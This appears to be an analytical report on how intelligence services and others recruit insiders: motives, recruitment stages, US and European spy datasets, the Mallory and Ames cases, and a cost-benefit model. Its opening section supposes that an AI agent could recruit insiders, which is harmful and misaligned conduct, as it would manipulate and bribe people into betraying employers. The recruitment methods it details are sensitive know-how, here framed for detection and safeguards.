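# Recruiting Insiders for Access to Critical Systems: Methods, Evidence and Safeguards

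## What an insider is, and the four motives used to classify spies

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, such as a control-room engineer, a clerk in a phone shop or an analyst with a security clearance. Most insiders never misuse that access. An insider who misuses it at an outsider's request is a recruited insider, and an outsider who seeks such cooperation is a recruiter. Recruiters have mostly been intelligence officers and criminals. A small group with money could in principle also recruit insiders, as could an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages or making payments. Their success would depend on how many of the people they approach agree, and on how many of those who refuse tell someone.

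Writers on espionage often use the word more narrowly. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) limits the term "insider spy" to a person whom a government has vetted, cleared and placed in a position of trust, and who then betrays that trust. The *Insider Threat Study* (2018) from NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, takes a much wider view, with profiles of spies, saboteurs, fraudsters, thieves of intellectual property and staff who do harm by accident. The wider sense is more useful for banks, phone companies and power plants, because many of the people with valuable access there hold no government clearance.

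### Why access is worth buying

Locks, guards, passwords and firewalls separate people who may enter from people who may not. An insider already has permission to enter. A recruiter therefore has to persuade a person instead of defeating a system, and much of what the insider then does looks like ordinary work.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had taken material from the US Defense Department without authority. Of the 45 people whose method the researchers could establish, 17 had carried the material out in a container, usually a briefcase or a gym bag, seven had hidden it on their bodies, and ten had removed nothing physical but had memorised what they meant to pass on. For 23 people, the researchers knew both the person's highest clearance and the classification of the stolen material. None of the 23 had taken anything classified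 above their own clearance.

An insider can do more than supply documents. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, guidance from CPNI, the British government's centre for protecting infrastructure, begins its list of offences with helping outsiders exploit a computer network, and also includes sabotage, fraud and illegal look-ups of records.

### Recruited, volunteer and planted insiders

A recruited insider responds to someone else's approach. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, passed secrets to a businessman who had befriended him and let him believe they were going to Taiwan when they were going to China (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). A volunteer, or walk-in, makes the offer unprompted. Robert Hanssen of the FBI did this in 1985, when he mailed an offer to the home of a Soviet embassy official. A planted insider takes a job in order to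 misuse its access. Edward Buchanan admitted to joining the US Air Force with a plan to sell classified information, but the authorities caught him before he received his clearance. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) describes both the Hanssen and Buchanan cases.

Volunteers outnumber recruits in the American records. Herbig and Wiskoff could establish how 148 spies began, and 94 of them had volunteered. Jaros and colleagues counted 47 volunteers and 24 recruits. Herbig found a narrower gap among people who began spying after 1990, of whom 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Family or friends, rather than intelligence officers, had brought in two-fifths of those recruits.

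These figures may understate recruitment. The authorities stopped 39 of the 150 spies in the 2002 study before they had passed any information, and only one of those 39 had been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The rest had volunteered or been recruited by friends or relatives. A volunteer has to contact a stranger, perhaps at an embassy under surveillance, and the stranger may be an undercover officer (28 of the 83 people in the Defense Department study dealt with one at some point). Someone whom a professional has chosen and cultivated runs less of that risk, and is presumably less likely to appear in a list of known spies.

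Planted insiders are rare. Jaros and colleagues counted nine out of 83, which may be too high because their definition included conduct such as refusing promotion to keep access to secrets.

Outsiders recruit a smaller share of insiders in cases other than espionage. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, tallies American fraud, sabotage, misuse and intellectual-property cases, most of them from federal criminal courts. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14.0%.

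### MICE

The usual acronym for why people spy is MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney and Irvin discuss each of these motives. Charney is a psychiatrist who has interviewed Hanssen and other convicted spies.

Money covers both greed and need, such as a relative's medical treatment or a child's education. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Charney and Irvin's examples include Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba, and they add that a spy may hold an ideology as a motive or use it only as an excuse. Coercion means that the person cooperates out of fear of punishment or exposure. Charney and Irvin consider it the least reliable basis for recruitment, since a coerced person will tend to do the minimum and look for a way out. Ego originally meant, fairly narrowly, an appetite for challenge,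 adventure and excitement, but later writers extend it to the wish to feel important.

*Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) calls the list's origin uncertain and cites the intelligence writer Leo Carl, who attributed the acronym MICE to the KGB. Charney and Irvin trace the list's first appearance in print to *On the Wrong Side*, the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979. Both accounts may be true, since Levchenko could have brought the KGB's thinking with him, although the letters spell a word only in English. Either way, the list began as practitioners' common sense, and Charney and Irvin say bluntly that no scientific research supports it.

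### What the four letters leave out

The most obvious gap in MICE is grievance. A person whose employer has passed them over, demoted or humiliated them may want revenge more than money, and may have no quarrel with their country. MICE also omits personal ties and the wish to please that comes with them, known technically as ingratiation. Michael Walker, a US Navy seaman, testified that he joined his father's spy ring "for the money and to please my father", but MICE covers only the first of these motives. East German intelligence sent men to court lonely secretaries in West German offices. Petkus classifies these operations as compromise, while Charney and Irvin classify them as ingratiation because they think the secretaries often acted out of genuine affection.

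Researchers at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department body, added such categories once they began coding real cases. Their lists changed between studies, as the table shows. The match between each category and its letter is approximate.

| MICE | PERSEREC study of 2017 | PERSEREC study of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | Money |
| Ideology | Divided loyalties | Ideology; divided loyalty |
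| Coercion | Coercion | Blackmail |
| Ego | Thrills; recognition or ego | Excitement |
| No letter | Disgruntlement; ingratiation | Revenge; ingratiation; career; honeytrap |

In the 2017 study, "divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. The category therefore covers communists and supporters of terrorist groups as well as people with ties to a second homeland. The 2019 study separates commitment to a cause from commitment to another country, so the two studies' figures for "ideology" are not comparable.

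MICE omits two common motives, disgruntlement and ingratiation. Coders for the 2017 study recorded 363 motives for 209 people, and these two made up 99 of them, or 27%. Counting both as ego, as a defender of MICE might, would make that category too broad to be useful for sorting, since Charney and Irvin concede that everything on the list except coercion could go under it. They also warn that four broad categories tempt analysts to force a person into one of them, so that they conclude Hanssen "was arrogant" and look no further.

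The omission of grievance from the four motives seems to matter more for some crimes than others. Security Magazine's *Refining insider threat profiles* says revenge was the most frequently reported motive in attacks on critical infrastructure, but not in banking and finance. The Software Engineering Institute found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 insiders across all its cases, and 34 of them had committed IT sabotage.

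A spy can also have more than one motive. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, described himself as a soldier for freedom. Petkus points out that Penkovsky's career had stalled because his father had served in the White Russian army, and that he asked his handlers for a general's commission and a photograph of himself in American uniform.

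### The PERSEREC database

The Defense Department founded PERSEREC in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, Michael's father, who had sold Navy codes for almost two decades. Its researchers have kept a database of American spies ever since. The first report, in 1992, covered 117 people, and Herbig's, the fourth, covers 209. She groups them by when they began spying rather than when they were arrested. Of the 209, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

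The database includes people who were not convicted of espionage because they defected, killed themselves before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, provided there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. The researchers worked from press reports, biographies and other published accounts, and used classified investigative files to fill some gaps. Over the years, several coders used a common codebook to record each person's job, clearance, route into spying, motive and sentence as variables.

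The coders recorded a single motive as the sole motive, and ranked multiple motives as primary, secondary or tertiary. A "strong motive" is a sole or primary one. Herbig ranks money as Bergersen's primary motive, followed by the wish to please a generous friend, then the recognition and the career he hoped for after leaving government. Bergersen denied that money was a motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling.

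How common a motive appears depends heavily on how it is counted. Ingratiation was a strong motive for seven of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, about one in ten, and a motive of any strength for 22, or a third. Herbig's percentages for motives of any strength are shares of the total number of motives rather than of people, which puts ingratiation at 16%. Her headline figure of 28% for money in the recent group is also a share of motives. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55%.

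### What the database cannot show

The data cover only Americans whose cases became public. Herbig and Wiskoff note that nobody outside government can know how many spies were identified in cases that remain classified, how many the authorities chose not to prosecute, and how many were never noticed. An older episode suggests how many cases could be missing. American codebreakers found codenames for some 350 cooperating Americans in Soviet cables from the Second World War, but courts convicted only a handful of people of espionage during the 1950s.

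Changes in law and official policy also affect the number of public espionage cases. Under a secret agreement of 1954, the CIA alone decided whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime to the Justice Department, and it seldom saw a reason to. President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976, the Carter administration began to favour trials, and new statutes let prosecutors use secret evidence without making it public. Public espionage cases then tripled in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff regard prosecution policy as the main cause of the apparent rises and falls in American spying, so the 1980s increase is weak evidence that more Americans were willing to spy.

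Comparisons with the newest group are also difficult because the definition of the offence widened. Classic espionage, meaning passing national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 95% of the 1980s group and 78% of the group after it. The rest are leakers, export-control violators, unregistered foreign agents and people who stole trade secrets. Herbig gives this wider definition as one reason why divided loyalties appear to have risen.

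Not everyone in the database was an insider, either. A quarter of the spies in the 2002 study held no clearance when they began, and some of those were helpers such as Andrew Daulton Lee, who took documents to Mexico City that his friend Christopher Boyce had removed from a defence contractor's vault. Coders inferred motives from written accounts, sometimes relying only on what the spy said after arrest. Herbig calls the ranking subjective, and with groups of about 70 people she uses only simple counts.

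The database's worst gap for estimating how often recruitment works is that it omits people who turned a recruiter down. It can show what motivated the people who spied, but it cannot show what share of people would accept the same offer, because it also omits the millions of cleared staff who never spied. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict who will spy. Four-fifths of the spies in the 2002 study had shown some behaviour that counts against a person in a clearance decision, but Herbig and Wiskoff note that such behaviour is too common among cleared staff, and spying too rare, for it to identify a spy.

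### Later datasets

Herbig's count stops at 2015, so it leaves out more recent American cases. Court Watch's *Open to work for America's enemies* covers two from the US Navy, those of Zhao, who pleaded guilty in 2023, and Wei, whom a jury convicted in 2025. The closest thing to a successor is the 2019 study by Jaros and colleagues, also from PERSEREC. Its coding is more rigorous, because two researchers worked on each case independently and a third settled disagreements. It is also narrower, covering only people who took Defense Department material, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017.

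Europe now has comparable studies. In *Espionage by Europeans*, Jonsson (2024) applied the approach of the large American studies to court convictions between 2010 and 2021 in European countries belonging to NATO or the EU. In 2026, Lindskog and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency published a study of 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, it draws on open sources and on interviews with prosecutors and journalists. The Swedish researchers concluded that the spies' motives varied but fitted MICE, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. This is not a demanding test, because the four categories can be stretched to cover many motives. The study also covers only convictions, so it misses spies who defected, killed themselves or received immunity, whom PERSEREC's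 researchers deliberately included.

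## How intelligence services recruit, stage by stage

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Randy Burkett in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists the six steps American officers follow to recruit foreigners as spies: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally either handing the agent over to another officer or ending contact. The CIA calls the employee who does this work a case officer. Burkett doesn't give hours or budgets for the steps, so an outsider can only roughly compare how much time and money each one takes.

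### The six steps

Spotting begins when analysts or policymakers name something the government wants to know, and the service looks for people who could provide it. This is probably the step that takes the least effort, since each name takes little time and people outside the service can do much of the work. *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017), an FBI affidavit, describes how China's Ministry of State Security uses academics, journalists and business people as go-betweens. The FBI believes that the ministry's Shanghai bureau has used staff of a large think tank, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, to spot and assess people. The person being spotted sees at most a message or an invitation that looks like ordinary networking. Spotting fails when the person turns out not to have the access the service wants.

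During assessment, the service checks whether that access is real and makes a first judgement of the person's motives, weaknesses and suitability. It now needs an officer or a go-between to talk to the person. The person may start to hear questions that do not quite fit the stated purpose of the contact, and these are the earliest sign worth reporting. The service can misread why the person is willing to talk, or fail to notice that the person has already told a security officer about the contact.

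In the development stage, the officer builds a relationship and finds out whether the person will respond to small requests. Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years at the CIA, calls it a long process in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*. The officer has to keep meeting someone who may never agree, and the process leaves records. According to Green, the Chinese services prefer to meet their sources inside China and will pay for the travel. Meeting there keeps their officers out of reach of foreign police, but the trips create flight and border records that somebody can check. Development fails when the person loses interest or mentions the new friend to an employer. The Swedish Security Service's *Counter-espionage* lists lectures on recruitment attempts among its protective measures, and these presumably make people more likely to tell their employer.

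The recruitment itself may take a single conversation, but it is when an officer has most to lose from a refusal. American guidance from the Second World War told officers to sound people out with half-suggestions and leave themselves a way out. A workplace rule that asks staff to report only outright requests for secrets would therefore miss much of what a recruiter does. Officers with diplomatic cover risk less because they are immune from prosecution, and the host government can only expel them. Euromaidan Press' *Sweden says it stopped Russian operation to discredit country and EU* covers a recent operation that Russian intelligence ran from a diplomatic mission with a recruited source. Sweden stopped it, but nobody will be prosecuted.

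Handling can last for years and leaves more evidence than any other stage. The recruited insider has to keep up a normal job while collecting material, passing it on and hiding the rewards. Burkett says that every hour a case officer spends on the street means many more at a desk, writing up the last meeting and preparing the next. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Europeans in the Swedish study of 70 convictions communicated through both physical handovers and digital channels. Either can expose a spy, and so can spending. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work.

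Recruits also burn out, break down or make so many mistakes that the service suspends contact. Others are exposed through no mistake of their own. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the CIA from 1953, spent his money carefully, but George Blake, a Soviet spy inside British intelligence, most likely betrayed him.

The last step, handing the recruit over to a new case officer, can undo the earlier ones. Polymeropoulos says that recruits quite often have second thoughts when the officer who recruited them leaves. One told him that he was really spying for Polymeropoulos, not for the US government.

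### From OSS guidance to RASCLS

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught little of this. Its preliminary school left out recruitment, and its advanced school covered recruiting and handling in two of its 50 blocks of instruction. Officers received a short list of suggestions. One was to put quality first, because a bad recruit could endanger a whole organisation. The list ended with a warning, in capitals, not to try to buy people.

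The warning suited the OSS, whose officers worked largely with people under foreign occupation and could appeal to patriotism. Burkett points out that they still faced a free-rider problem, because someone who wanted the occupier gone could leave the risk to others and still benefit. During the Cold War the CIA turned to officials of communist governments, and the warning lost much of its force. Burkett says that the average case officer, asked why people spy, would now recite the four MICE motives and think of money first.

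He objects that MICE teaches officers to look for weaknesses and to think of the relationship as control. He quotes Christopher Felix, a postwar operations officer who had repeatedly seen American colleagues cut off a recruit's funds as punishment. Felix thought this reduced the recruit to a pensioner and often produced unreliable information.

Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, an acronym that his colleague Steve Kleinman made from six principles in *Influence*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

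- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Authority: they tend to comply with someone who seems to have power or expertise.
- Scarcity: they want a thing more when it may soon be gone.
- Commitment: they try to stay consistent with what they have already said or done.
- Liking: they are readier to agree with someone who resembles or praises them.
- Social proof: they take other people's behaviour as a guide to their own.

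Commitment is probably the most important of these for a security officer. Burkett notes that it is easier to ask a person for something secret once they have handed over a minor internal item, such as a staff telephone directory. If an employee reports the minor request, the employer can step in before any serious loss.

MICE lists reasons a person might have for spying, while RASCLS lists ways someone else might sway that person. To test whether either framework predicts who will agree, researchers would need to rate people before anyone approached them, then compare those who agreed with those who refused. Burkett reports no such test, and the PERSEREC database could not supply the data for one because it omits refusals.

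Burkett relies instead on social psychology and old cases. Cialdini's experiments found, for example, that people were more likely to accept a modest request if they had first heard a less attractive one. Burkett illustrates this with a Boy Scout who offered Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket, then sold him two one-dollar chocolate bars. Agreeing to spy can lead to life imprisonment, and Burkett cites no experiment showing that the technique works for a decision that serious.

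His cases are even weaker evidence, because he explains them in hindsight. He says Popov spied partly because his case officer reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. If so, the CIA benefited from a chance resemblance. Ames volunteered, walking into the Soviet embassy in 1985 with the intention of making a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counter-intelligence chief there, persuaded him that the KGB's main concern was his safety, and Ames wrote out the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. This kind of influence may explain why Ames went on spying for nine years, but it cannot explain why he first went to the embassy.

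Burkett says he believes RASCLS is the better list, and it seems right to treat that as his opinion. An employer could not use either list to identify which staff would agree to be recruited.

### How often a service does the recruiting

The full cycle accounts for a minority of known American cases, because most of the spies volunteered and family or friends brought in many of the rest. After 1990, foreign services recruited 16 of the 66 people whose route into spying Herbig could classify, or about a quarter. The table gives her counts for all three periods, with the last column calculated from them.

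| Began spying | Volunteers | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends | Service recruits as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 | 39% |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 | 20% |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 | 24% |

Friends and relatives who recruit someone can skip most of the early work, because they already know what access the person has and whether the person trusts them. A service doesn't need to spot volunteers, but it has to work out whether their offers are traps.

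Volunteers take on much of the risk that an intelligence service would otherwise bear, because the FBI watches the embassies they are most likely to approach and tries to tap the telephones there. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed classified testimony, took some of the pages to the Soviet Military Office. The FBI saw him arrive, phoned him posing as Soviets and arrested him after he asked for $5,000. By his own account, he had already handed over more than 40 pages. The authorities stopped 39% of the 1980s group before they passed anything, compared with 9% of the earlier group and 28% of the later one. Herbig attributes the 1980s peak to young enlisted volunteers who tried to make money and usually failed.

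She also finds it heartening that long spying careers have become rarer. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Some of that fall may not be real, because anyone who started in 2008 and had not been caught by 2015 is missing from the data, and the missing careers are likely to be long ones.

### The case of Kevin Mallory

Kevin Mallory sent classified documents to a Chinese intelligence officer less than three months after a stranger first wrote to him. He had spent 20 years in American intelligence, partly as a CIA case officer, so he knew the recruitment cycle from the recruiter's side. Judge Niemeyer (2022) sets out the facts in *US v. Kevin Mallory*, the appeal ruling that upheld Mallory's conviction.

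The earliest chance to prevent the loss came well before the approach, because Mallory would have had much less to sell without his classified papers. His clearance ended when he left government service in October 2012, but in 2017 he still had the papers, including slides from a presentation he had given at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In February 2017 someone claiming to be a Chinese business recruiter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn, where recruiters can also approach people in bulk. Mallory was working for himself and had missed at least two mortgage payments. The recruiter put him in touch with "Michael Yang", who said he worked for a think tank. By their video call on 21 February, Yang was expressing interest in an American missile-defence system. As a former intelligence officer, Mallory had good reason to report this. But he had no employer to notice his debts or ask about his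 new contacts, and checks on cleared staff no longer applied to him.

Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and emailed Yang three unclassified documents as "examples". He later told investigators that during this trip he realized Yang and Yang's supervisor were intelligence officers looking for US secrets. Around the same time, he asked at least two former colleagues at a US agency to connect him with a particular department there. Green's affidavit records only that they did not. In a transcript reposted on the blog chinhdangvu1, prosecutors say that former colleagues grew suspicious and reported him to CIA security. The sourcing is thin, but if the account is right, people who knew Mallory were the first to notice the problem.

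The best opportunity came on 21 April, when Mallory returned from a second trip to Shanghai. Customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport found $16,500 in his hand luggage, although he had declared no more than $10,000. They also found a phone that he said was a present for his wife, but Yang had supplied it for secret messages. The officers let him correct the form, charged him duty and allowed him to leave, ten days before he transmitted the first document.

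A few days later Mallory had a clerk at a FedEx store near his home scan nine documents and shred the paper copies. The store's cameras recorded this, which later helped the prosecution but did not prevent the disclosures. Yang received two documents in early May and pressed for more, while Mallory held out for another payment. By then Mallory had completed the steps needed to send at least five documents, according to *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. One of the five contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States.

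Mallory then helped to expose himself. After the airport search he again asked a former colleague for a meeting, saying he wanted his contact with Chinese intelligence on the record, perhaps to prepare an innocent explanation. He met a CIA investigator on 12 May and the FBI on 24 May. While he was showing the FBI how the phone worked, it displayed messages he had expected it to delete. The FBI copied the phone's contents, found more messages by about 2 June and arrested him on 22 June. He received a 20-year sentence.

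Yang's side seems to have hoped for a much longer relationship. Mallory told the FBI that the Chinese officers had encouraged him to get a job with the US government, which he was already trying to do. A post with access to secrets would have required a new clearance, and the investigators vetting him could have asked about his missed mortgage payments and two recent trips to Shanghai.

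## Payment as a motive for espionage

Money has been the leading motive of American spies since 1947, and Kevin Mallory's missed mortgage payments fit that pattern. The table shows Herbig's figures for how many spies had each motive beside her figures for each motive's share of all recorded motives. The two are easy to confuse. The middle column is calculated from her counts.

| Began spying | Money a strong motive | Money a motive of any strength | Money as a share of all motives |
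|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 30 of 68 people (44%) | 41 of 68 people (60%) | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 47 of 74 people (63%) | 58 of 74 people (78%) | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 25 of 67 people (37%) | 37 of 67 people (55%) | 28% |

The last column exaggerates the decline of money as a motive, because coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person in the first group and two per person in the last. If someone spies for money and also to please a friend, money counts as half of that person's motives, however badly they wanted it. The number of people who spied for money alone did fall, from 26 in the 1980s group to seven in the group after it. The wider definition of espionage probably explains some of that fall, since it includes people who leak to journalists, who seldom do so for money.

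In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) built a separate database of 139 Americans charged with spying. Money was the primary motive for 55.4% of them and played some part for 62.6%. Taylor and Snow classed people who sold secrets out of resentment at low pay as disgruntled, so a looser definition of financial motive would raise the share attributed to money.

Money seems to matter more to spies who volunteer than to those whom a foreign service recruits. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, tabulated 148 American cases up to 1998 for the Defense Security Service. Money was a motive for 73% of the volunteers and 53% of the recruits. Perhaps people who want money badly enough look for a buyer themselves.

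### What spies earned

Herbig calls espionage "a loser's game", and for most people her payment figures bear that out. They cover 172 of the 209 spies.

| Total received | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 (35%) | 41 (60%) | 34 (68%) |
| Under $10,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 |

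The top row is a poor guide to what buyers would pay. Of the 94 people who received nothing, the authorities stopped 46 before they could hand anything over. Another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not seek payment. Of the 16 people who were paid after 1990, 12 received at least $10,000.

Only four people became millionaires from spying: Larry Wu-Tai Chin, John Walker, Clyde Conrad and Aldrich Ames. All of them started before 1990. Fischer points out that the largest payments usually built up over long periods, so there may be no newer millionaires simply because long spying careers have become less common.

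Some people have taken the same risks for far less. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 reports for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008, at $800 to $1,500 each. He would have earned at most $45,000 from them. During those years he went back to work for the US military and regained his Top Secret clearance. He received a three-year prison sentence.

More than half of the 70 people convicted in Europe in the Swedish study received money, according to Science Norway, compared with about a third of the Americans who began after 1990. The two figures are hard to compare because the American group includes leakers and people whom the authorities stopped early. A payment also doesn't prove that money was the motive. Taylor and Snow say that intelligence officers learn to bring money into the relationship as soon as possible, because a payment and a signed receipt look like a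 contract. Even a small fee for harmless work can therefore be worth reporting.

### The choice as an inequality

Economists often treat a crime as a gamble, in which the offender weighs a gain against a possible loss. On this view, an insider accepts an offer if:

B > p × (F + C) + M

B is the payment, and p is the insider's estimate of the chance of detection. F is the sum the insider would pay to avoid prison, C is the career income a conviction would destroy, and M is the moral cost, in dollars, of betraying colleagues or country. The insider bears M regardless, but bears F and C only if caught, so p multiplies those two.

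Take an employee who earns $70,000 a year, roughly what Ames earned. Suppose a conviction would cost them $1 million in lost pay, about 14 years' salary, and they would pay another $1 million to stay out of prison. If they think the chance of detection is 10%, their expected loss is $200,000. Adding a deliberately low $25,000 for their moral reluctance means they should refuse any offer below $225,000.

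| Situation | Gain | Expected cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $50,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 | Refuse |
| Offer of $200,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 | Refuse |
| Offer of $50,000; perceived chance of detection falls to 1% | $50,000 | $45,000 | Accept |
| Offer of $50,000; debts threaten the person's job | $300,000 | $225,000 | Accept |

In the last row, the employee believes they have a one-in-four chance of losing their clearance over unpaid debts, and with it a career worth $1 million in future pay. If the $50,000 would clear those debts, it also saves them $250,000 in expected pay. The payment is then worth $300,000 to the employee, six times what the recruiter spends.

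These numbers are invented, and with different ones a bigger offer could change the answer. But a bigger offer increases the insider's gain only by its own amount, while a change in p affects everything the insider stands to lose. In the example, an employer who convinces staff that the chance of detection is 20% instead of 10% adds another $200,000 to the expected cost.

For most people, M is probably so high that none of this arithmetic matters. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. Their estimate can include only known spies, but spying would still be very rare even if the true number were many times higher.

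Some evidence suggests that debt matters in real cases. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209 people she studied, or a third, had debt trouble before they began spying, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted the spying in 16 cases. William Bell, who worked at Hughes Aircraft and sold information to Polish intelligence, said his handler "had found a fool who needed money". However, Herbig gives no matching figure for cleared staff who never spied, so it is unclear whether a third is unusually high.

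Insiders can also badly misjudge their chance of being caught. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon weapons analyst, telling his friend Tai Shen Kuo that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. It also filmed Kuo assuring Bergersen that he would only take notes from the report, and tucking a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

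### Ames, Walker and Cavanagh

Ames's first sale is a good test of the inequality because he later explained his reasoning at length. He had separated from his first wife in 1983, agreeing to pay her $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of debts. Together these came to $45,950, just under the $50,000 he later asked the KGB for. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) reports that he thought the settlement might bankrupt him. He later remembered owing much less and told a senator that his situation had not been "truly desperate", but his decision in 1985 depended on how desperate it felt at the time.

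He also believed the sale would be safe and almost harmless. His superiors and the FBI had approved his meetings with Soviet embassy officials, so a visit to the embassy looked like part of his job. He planned to name only two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed the KGB already controlled them, so he considered the information "essentially valueless". In terms of the inequality, he thought both p and M were close to zero, so $50,000 was enough.

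On 13 June 1985, less than a month after collecting the cash, Ames handed over documents that identified more than ten CIA and FBI sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says he did so without prompting from the KGB or any promise of more money, so money alone does not explain the disclosure. The committee's account is also hard to reconcile with Burkett's, in which a KGB officer's show of concern for his safety won Ames over. Ames could not fully explain his decision. He compared his state of mind to sleepwalking, but also recalled being sure that he could have as much money as he would ever need.

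Ames had already committed a crime that could send him to prison for many years, so a second one added less to the penalty than the first had. This may partly explain why he went on to name the sources. He also admitted that he named them partly because they were well placed to tell the CIA about him. According to Taylor and Snow, his reports to the KGB led to the deaths of at least ten people.

By May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames more than $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him. The committee puts his likely total at about $2.5 million, while Taylor and Snow give a minimum of $1,397,300. Either figure was exceptional. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes court testimony calling the amount surprisingly high, because the Russians "are notoriously thrifty" in paying their spies.

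Ames agreed to forfeit the proceeds and received a life sentence. He died in prison in January 2026, according to Ujasusi Blog's *Aldrich Ames (1941–2026)*, which would mean he spent almost 32 years there. Even if he had kept all $2.5 million, it would have come to about $61,000 for each year he spent spying or in prison, less than his CIA salary.

Like Ames, John Walker made a large sum from many years of spying. He earned more than $1 million over almost 20 years, or at least $50,000 a year on average. Both men had continuing access to material the Soviets wanted and could keep delivering it. High pay may have encouraged them to continue, but they reached such totals only because nobody caught them for so long.

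Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, worked on radar techniques and was in serious financial trouble. He offered information for $25,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed was from the KGB. Cavanagh later said he had chosen to sell secrets because he had no idea how to rob a bank. He received a life sentence on 23 May 1985.

Ames and Cavanagh were both in debt, asked for fairly modest sums and received life sentences. Ames knew how to reach a real KGB officer and had an official reason to enter the embassy, while Cavanagh had to trust a stranger. Failures like Cavanagh's were common among volunteers. Fischer found that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, but only 7% of recruited spies before they could do any damage.

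### Whether higher pay would help

Raising salaries gives employees more to lose. In the example above, a 10% pay rise would cost the employer $7,000 a year for every employee, including the great majority who would never consider spying. It would increase C by $100,000, but at a 10% chance of detection, this would add only $10,000 to the expected cost of spying. Raising the perceived chance of detection from 10% to 15% would add $100,000.

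Changes in American military pay provide a rough test, which suggests that low pay was not the main cause of spying for money. Taylor and Snow say that low-ranking personnel earned very little until pay rises in the early 1980s, and that many of the spies in their study wanted to clear debts or live more lavishly. Money was the sole motive for 71% of the enlisted spies. If low pay had been the main cause, money should have become a less common motive after the rises, but it was a strong motive for 47 of the people in Herbig's data who began spying in the 1980s, compared with 30 in the previous 33 years.

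This comparison is inconclusive, because the change in prosecution policy also raised the number of known cases in the 1980s. It does suggest the pay rises were not enough to stop badly paid volunteers from trying. A decent salary didn't stop Ames either, because his financial trouble came from a divorce, a car loan and growing credit card bills.

Some people also value money for more than what it can buy. Herbig quotes a later interview in which Ames said he had wanted the money because it showed he "was not a failure". She also cites Charney, who interviewed Hanssen and two other spies with money motives and concluded that the underlying motive is most often a fear of failure. A pay rise might do little to satisfy someone who mainly wants proof of success, especially if colleagues get the same rise.

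Help with debt would be better targeted. Taylor and Snow note that the indebted soldiers turned to the KGB and similar services instead of to family, friends or banks. Ames could have covered everything he owed under his separation agreement with a $50,000 loan from his employer. But such help works only if employees admit they are in trouble, and people who think they could lose their clearance because of debt have good reason to hide it.

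## Ideology, divided loyalty, grievance and ego

Money was the strong motive for 102 of the 209 Americans in the PERSEREC database, adding up the figures for Herbig's three groups. Another 102 spied mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, out of grievance, to please someone, or for excitement or recognition. The remaining five were coerced.

Divided loyalties were the strong motive for 22% of the people who began spying before 1980, 18% of those who began in the 1980s and 35% of those who began after 1990. In the most recent group, 24 people had divided loyalties as a motive and 25 had money. The table counts everyone who had each motive at any strength, and the percentages are each motive's share of all the motives that coders recorded.

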